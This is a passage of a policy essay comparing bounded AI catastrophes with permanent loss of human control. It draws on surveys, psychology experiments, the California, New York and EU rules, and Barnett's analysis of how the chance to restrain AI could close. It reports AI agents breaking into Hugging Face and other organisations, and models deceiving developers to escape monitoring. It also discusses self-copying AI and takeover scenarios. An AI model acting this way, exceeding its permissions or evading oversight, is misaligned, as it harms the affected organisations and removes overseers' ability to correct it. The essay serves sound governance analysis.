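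The 7-point difference between the AI Impacts survey's 10 per cent and the tournament's 3 per cent for extinction is not a valid estimate of the chance of permanent disempowerment. The figures come from different people in different years, and the tournament's forecasts stop at 2100 while the main AI Impacts question has no deadline.

Other polls also combine the outcomes. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of humanity's downfall, defined as extinction by 2050 or a comparable permanent and serious loss of control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought it was low, and some declined to guess because they thought too little was known.

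Another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a much lower threshold. It surveyed 272 experts in several anonymous rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts thought 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing one by 2030. This definition covers both temporary harm, such as a month-long cyberattack that cost $101 billion, and the start of a permanent tyranny. "Power centralisation" was among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even after the experts allowed for cost-effective precautions, but the researchers did not ask whether anyone could later take the power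 back.

Forecasters could answer a better question, such as the chance that in 2100 at least a billion people are alive but have no realistic way to regain control from an AI system or an AI-backed regime. Their answers would be hard to score. By 2100 everyone will know whether a tenth of humanity died in some five-year period, but they may not know whether a regime is permanent, since even a century in power is weak evidence that it will last for ever. A tournament could still ask about signs that people can check, such as whether officials can shut down the systems that run the army.

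### Loss of control and the chance to recover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, treats loss of control as a separate risk. It describes the risk's likelihood, nature and timing as "unusually ambiguous", as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. It concludes that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

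A loss of control can be temporary, as it was when OpenAI contained those agents. A forecast of loss of control would therefore cover both bounded and permanent harms, much as the AI Impacts question combines deaths and disempowerment.

One of experts' main disagreements is about whether people could recover. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that 82 per cent of the pairs had incompatible conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from values.

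According to one comparison, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do. LeCun in effect predicts a series of bounded harms, because he expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy in effect predicts a permanent harm, and answers that people can correct cybersecurity mistakes but would have no second chance after an existential failure.

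Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests, who are not a representative sample, and used language models to fill in speakers' unstated premises. Still, their result suggests that evidence about how well people recover from smaller AI failures could settle more of the argument than further debate about how bad extinction would be. It wouldn't settle all of it, because recovering from the failures of weak systems may reveal little about whether people could recover from those of strong ones.

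### What the public expects

YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that humans would lose control of it.

The poll comes a little closer than the expert surveys to separating the two outcomes. Since 63 per cent of respondents thought a loss of control likely and 53 per cent thought the destruction of humanity likely, at least 10 per cent must have thought the first likely but not the second. They may have imagined a permanent loss that people survive, or expected people to regain control later. "Somewhat likely" is also vague. Someone who chooses it might say 5 per cent if asked for a number, so the poll does not show that the typical American puts the risk at 53 per cent.

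### Parfit's question put to the public

The comparison depends on severity as well as likelihood. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how bad people judge extinction to be, using samples of the British public, the American public and British students, 2,507 people in all. They adapted Parfit's comparison, replacing his war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent catastrophe, or between that catastrophe and extinction.

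In the standard version, only about 23 per cent of those who gave this ranking thought the greater difference was between the two catastrophes. The rest thought it was between no catastrophe and the death of 80 per cent, as Parfit had predicted most people would. Schubert, Caviola and Faber then changed the story to find out why.

The share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose to between 40 and 50 per cent in three versions of the scenario. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, a virus killed nobody but made 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children. In the third, participants were told to think about the long-term consequences, including that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and continue for a very long time. The share rose to about three-quarters in a version where survivors went on to have a future much better than the present, with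 no war, crime or poverty.

The infertility version is the most revealing because it removes the mass killing but keeps the difference between a humanity that continues and one that doesn't. The share of people who thought like Parfit about doubled, which suggests that in the standard version many people were thinking mainly of the victims and hardly at all of the centuries afterwards. Overlooking future lives is different from rejecting their value. Someone with a considered person-affecting view would presumably not have changed her answer after a reminder that humanity might have a long future.

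The results give only limited support to longtermism, though. Even with the reminder, about half or more of the participants thought the first 80 per cent of deaths made the bigger difference. The version with a wonderful future persuaded most people, but it assumed that survival would lead to such a future, which Thorstad and others doubt. The experiment was also a less extreme test than Parfit's. In a world of 8 billion people, his second war kills 80 million more people than his first, while the experiment's worse catastrophe kills 1.6 billion more than its lesser one. People who count only deaths should favour the common answer in both cases, but by a far smaller margin in the experiment.

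The experiments also leave out the case in which everyone lives under a regime that nobody can remove. The answers about the wonderful future suggest that people would care about this case once they thought about what the regime prevented. This is a guess, though, and people might react less strongly to a comfortable regime than to extinction because it has no victims to picture. An experiment could test this by adding two outcomes, a harsh dictatorship that falls after 50 years and a mild one that never does, and asking which is worse. Varying harshness and duration separately would show which of them people were responding to.

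### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics often say warnings about extinction distract from harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, headlines about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits. They then rated how likely and how worrying various effects of AI were.

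In a study by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones, whatever they had read. The study was large enough that Hoes and Gilardi are unlikely to have missed a large drop in concern about immediate harms.

AI researchers show a similar pattern. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent thought so about the manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Someone can think disaster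 has a 10 per cent chance of happening and still worry more, day to day, about something else.

The experiments can't rule out every kind of distraction. Participants saw a few headlines and answered straight afterwards, so the results don't show what years of such coverage would do. People can also take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but time and money are limited. A parliament has a limited number of days to debate AI, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to alignment research can't give the same million to people who wrongly lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm. Warnings about extinction could change those decisions even if every voter stayed just as worried about bias.

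The distinction between immediate and existential harm also does not exactly match the one between bounded and permanent harm. Misinformation is an immediate problem, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario it helps weaken a society until it can no longer recover. A voter who worries about deepfakes but has never thought about extinction may therefore be worried about one of the causes of a permanent loss.

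## When do the two concerns call for different policies?

Nobody can prosecute a company for reducing humanity's potential, so lawmakers have to choose harms that a court or an inspector could recognise. California and New York chose deaths, injuries and damage to property. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also mentions irreversible change, but companies don't have to sign it.

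### What the rules count as a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

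- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, set the threshold at 100 people.

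New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. During negotiations, she reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the Act now defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage to property.

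The EU published a code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers who sign to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It sets no minimum number of deaths for any of the four. Signatories must also look for other risks. In doing so, they must draw on examples that include concentration of power, and consider, among other features, whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

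Irreversible damage also shortens the deadline for reporting. A signatory has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and to deal with the remaining risk, so a developer could treat an incident as resolved even when the harm can't be undone.

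### Losses that cross no threshold

The table applies these rules to five invented cases. The answers are a reading of the texts, and a court might disagree.

| Case | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A group uses AI to make a pathogen that kills 20 million people | Covered | Covered |
| AI agents escape their developer's control and destroy $2 billion of property before people stop them | Covered | Covered |
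| Plotters take power without bloodshed, using AI that obeys them | Probably not covered | Perhaps, as a concentration of power |
| People lose their influence over several decades as AI takes over their roles | Not covered | Perhaps, as a risk to society as a whole |
| Voters adopt a charter that nobody can amend, and AI enforces it | Not covered | Doubtful |

The two cases that every rule covers are bounded harms. In the coup, the AI doesn't evade anyone's control, and the plotters supervise everything it does. A president who lawfully replaced officials with machines would also benefit from the exclusion for federal activity. Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident. The single-incident condition also excludes some bounded harms. If 10,000 separate incidents each injured 40 people, 400,000 people would be hurt, but none of the incidents would legally count as a catastrophe.

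The EU's definition of loss of control is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns control over a model. People might be able to shut down any one AI system but be unable to manage if they shut them all down, which is roughly the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The American laws do better with the early stages of an AI takeover. Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. If a takeover began with this sort of deception, a regulator could therefore learn of it while people could still stop it.

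The incidents of July 2026 show how much the wording of reporting rules matters. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and The Korea Times reports that three of Anthropic's models hacked into three other organisations during testing. The EU code requires a serious cyberattack to be reported within five days. California's threshold for harm is so high that a developer's duty to report such an attack could depend on whether the models had deceived the developer.

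To cover slow losses, lawmakers would need regular measurements, such as a yearly test of whether a tax office could work for a month with its AI switched off. Lowering the law's death threshold would not close the gap. California already requires a yearly review of some definitions in SB 53, but the review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as a catastrophic risk.

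### What developers promise

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold than the states did. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A risk qualified for close tracking only if its damage would be immediate or have no feasible remedy. But the risk also had to be measurable, which would tend to exclude a gradual loss of influence.

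Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave, comes closer to distinguishing permanent from bounded harm. Anthropic writes that humanity doesn't have to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but does have to avoid mistakes it can't recover from. The company therefore asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period. It also wants to avoid giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody can take back, at least for now.

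The constitution also forbids Claude from helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part, so Anthropic hopes Claude will refuse in their place.

These are statements of what a company wants, and training may not produce it. The two aims are also in some tension. An AI system that always accepts correction is less likely to take over, but it gives more power to whoever does the correcting. A system that refuses to help with a coup limits that power only if its makers can't train the refusal away. People outside the company would therefore need to be able to check what it had trained its models to do.

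### Measures that help with both

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, in fields ranging from AI safety to infrastructure, democracy and discrimination, about 27 ways to reduce the risks of AI. Three measures stood out as effective and technically feasible: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. The survey records opinions about the measures, not the results of using them, but it is encouraging that people who worry about such different harms could favour the same ones.

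Some policies address both concerns. A report about a small failure helps other developers avoid it, and may also be the only warning of a system that would later resist control. Good security stops criminals from stealing a model and using it for a cyberattack. It also prevents a theft that nobody could reverse, since thieves can copy a stolen model as often as they like.

The rules use these measures only in part. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and California gives them 15 days, but both keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries. The earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030. The final law instead requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and the transparency report for a new model must state how far outsiders were involved. Signatories of the EU code must normally have independent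 evaluators test their models, unless they search and can't find anyone qualified.

Before an AI system is released, auditors can check it for a secret loyalty or an ability to make weapons. But a system that does an official's job honestly and well should pass every test, even if a million systems like it would leave people with no influence.

Fines and compensation mainly help with bounded harms. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability for developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. This could make companies more careful in general. But a company can expect to pay for a disaster only if courts still work afterwards, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the least reversible harms. The RAISE Act's penalties are small in any case, with a maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation,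 which is at most 0.6 per cent of the yearly revenue of a developer large enough to face it.

### Measures that mainly protect later choice

An expiry clause ends a law or a power on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. This reverses the usual advantage of the status quo. Suppose a restriction on AI stays in force until somebody repeals it, and the chance of repeal is 10 per cent in each decade. It has a 59 per cent chance of still being in force after 50 years. If it instead expires every ten years, and the legislature renews it 70 per cent of the time, that chance falls to about 17 per cent.

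Legislatures can get into the habit of renewing laws that are due to expire, or remove the expiry clause altogether. The Patriot Act, which extended American surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had 16 provisions that were due to expire. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two finally lapsed in 2020.

Expiry clauses also work better for rules that can lapse without permanent harm. If a surveillance power lapses too early, the legislature can pass it again, having lost perhaps a year of protection. But if a ban on publishing dangerous models lapses for a year, someone may publish one, and renewing the ban won't undo that. In the example above, the restriction that expires has an 83 per cent chance of lapsing within 50 years, which would be alarming if a single lapse could be fatal. It would therefore make sense to attach expiry clauses to powers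 over people, and to require a deliberate vote before anyone may do something irreversible with AI.

Leaving the resources of space undivided would keep later choices open and require people now alive to give up very little. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states from claiming territory beyond Earth. Governments could add a 50-year agreement not to divide up other star systems, and replace it if they thought of something better. A division that settlers had carried out and could defend would be much harder to change. Such an agreement would not prevent a pandemic or a cyberattack, so someone who worried only about bounded harms would have little reason to work on it.

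Limits on concentrated power are more useful in the short run. A rule that no single official may command a country's military AI would protect people from a brief, brutal dictatorship as well as a permanent one. But it might also slow the response to an attack, so people who feared a sudden disaster more than tyranny might prefer a single commander.

### Keeping the ability to restrain AI

A government that doesn't want to restrict AI today might want to later. The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* quotes a warning that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that opportunity.

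Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a plan for governments to restrain AI development. They would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips. They would also restrict research that made the ban easier to evade, and rival states would inspect one another. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

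The plan concentrates on training because training is the easiest stage to control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. Barnett lists 15 developments that could defeat the plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

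| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; a new approach to AI; creating a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips, or of new ones; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; dependence on AI; a world with more independent powers |
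| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

These ratings are his own judgements. He may be too optimistic about the influence of AI companies, which could be very hard to reverse if governments came to depend on them for revenue and to run public services.

Efficiency is the most difficult item on the list because estimates of how fast it improves range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly drop in the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and a secret site could hide 1,000, the site could train that model about four years from now at the slow rate, or little more than one year from now at the fast rate.

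Nobody can say in advance which development will be decisive, so Barnett advises governments to act early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing better ways to monitor chips, following what AI systems can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. These measures are a good example of how to keep future options open, because none would halt AI development and he expects them to cost relatively little. People who mainly want AI's medical benefits would therefore have little reason to object.

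But none of the five would slow the improvement in efficiency, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. Tracking chips would therefore preserve the option of restraint for only a limited time. If governments also cut the rate of improvement from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.7, the secret site in the example would need over eight years instead of four. That would require restricting research, a much larger step than tracking chips.

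Barnett's measures also conflict with the aim of dispersing power. He wants governments to steer small buyers away from owning AI chips and towards renting computing power from large data centres. Chips in a few large data centres are easier to inspect and restrict than chips owned by thousands of firms and universities, but they are also easier for a would-be dictator to seize. Governments could reduce this conflict by keeping the chips together but dividing authority over them. For example, a would-be dictator would struggle to recruit inspectors from a rival state. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

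### Slowing down

In September 2026 the debate moved from keeping the option of restraint to using it. The Korea Times reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. He estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years.

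President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. Other objections to a slowdown apply whether or not the companies can be trusted. There is no agreed estimate of the danger, so nobody can show that a slowdown of a particular length would do more good than harm, and the harm includes deaths that better medicine might have prevented. A country that slowed down alone could also fall behind its rivals. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had warned in July about AI evading human control, which suggests some common ground, but as Barnett argues, governments are unlikely to restrain themselves for long unless they can verify that their rivals are doing the same.

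An agreement between the leading companies on the pace of development could also protect their lead over everyone else. Outside evaluators pose less of this risk, and they would be useful even if nobody slowed down.

Aguirre tries to preserve AI's medical benefits by restricting only some kinds of AI. He would impose hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and would block the development of AGI while encouraging "Tool AI". A tool might be extremely good at finding drugs without being able to act alone across many fields. He accepts that people may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, but says that "such a momentous and irreversible decision" belongs to humanity as a whole. The conflict between the living and later generations largely disappears if tools can cure most diseases, but it remains if a cure for ageing needs AGI. Nobody yet knows which is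 true.

Whether someone supports slowing AI can depend on whether they consider only bounded harms or permanent ones too. Suppose a one-year slowdown would halve a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, saving 1 million lives on average, but would also delay medicines that would have saved 2 million. People who consider only bounded harms should then reject the slowdown. But suppose it would also lower the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, that would spare 8 million people now alive from living under one, and it would lower the risk for everyone born later. Many people would then think the slowdown worthwhile.

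If governments could enforce the slowdown only by creating an authority that might become a tyranny, the slowdown could raise the chance of a permanent loss by the same tenth of a point, even while lowering the chance of a pandemic.

### Control that outlasts the danger

The two aims conflict most directly over central control. MacAskill and Assadi, for example, consider a world government that prevents extinction but causes a permanent loss.

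How much control governments need depends partly on when they start. As long as dangerous training requires tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. As training gets cheaper, they have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Barnett mentions regularly interviewing researchers about their work and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Once someone releases a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor every computer that could run it. For an AI system that could survive on its own, he cites research on measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet.

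People who fear a permanent tyranny therefore have a reason to support modest controls early, since later controls would have to intrude much more on ordinary life. This argument holds only if the early controls stay modest. An agency that began by counting chips would have the staff, the legal powers and probably the ambition to do more. Barnett considers whether governments will be able to restrain AI, but not what else they might do with such an agency.

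Governments could make such an agency harder to abuse by giving it powers over chips but not people, drawing its inspectors from rival states, keeping humans in the posts where someone might need to refuse an order, and having its powers lapse unless several legislatures renewed them. Each of these safeguards would make the agency weaker. Inspectors from rival states may disagree about whether a site is dangerous, and one legislature could end the agency's powers by voting against renewal. A government that expected an attack within months would probably want to drop most of the safeguards, and it would be hard to restore them afterwards.
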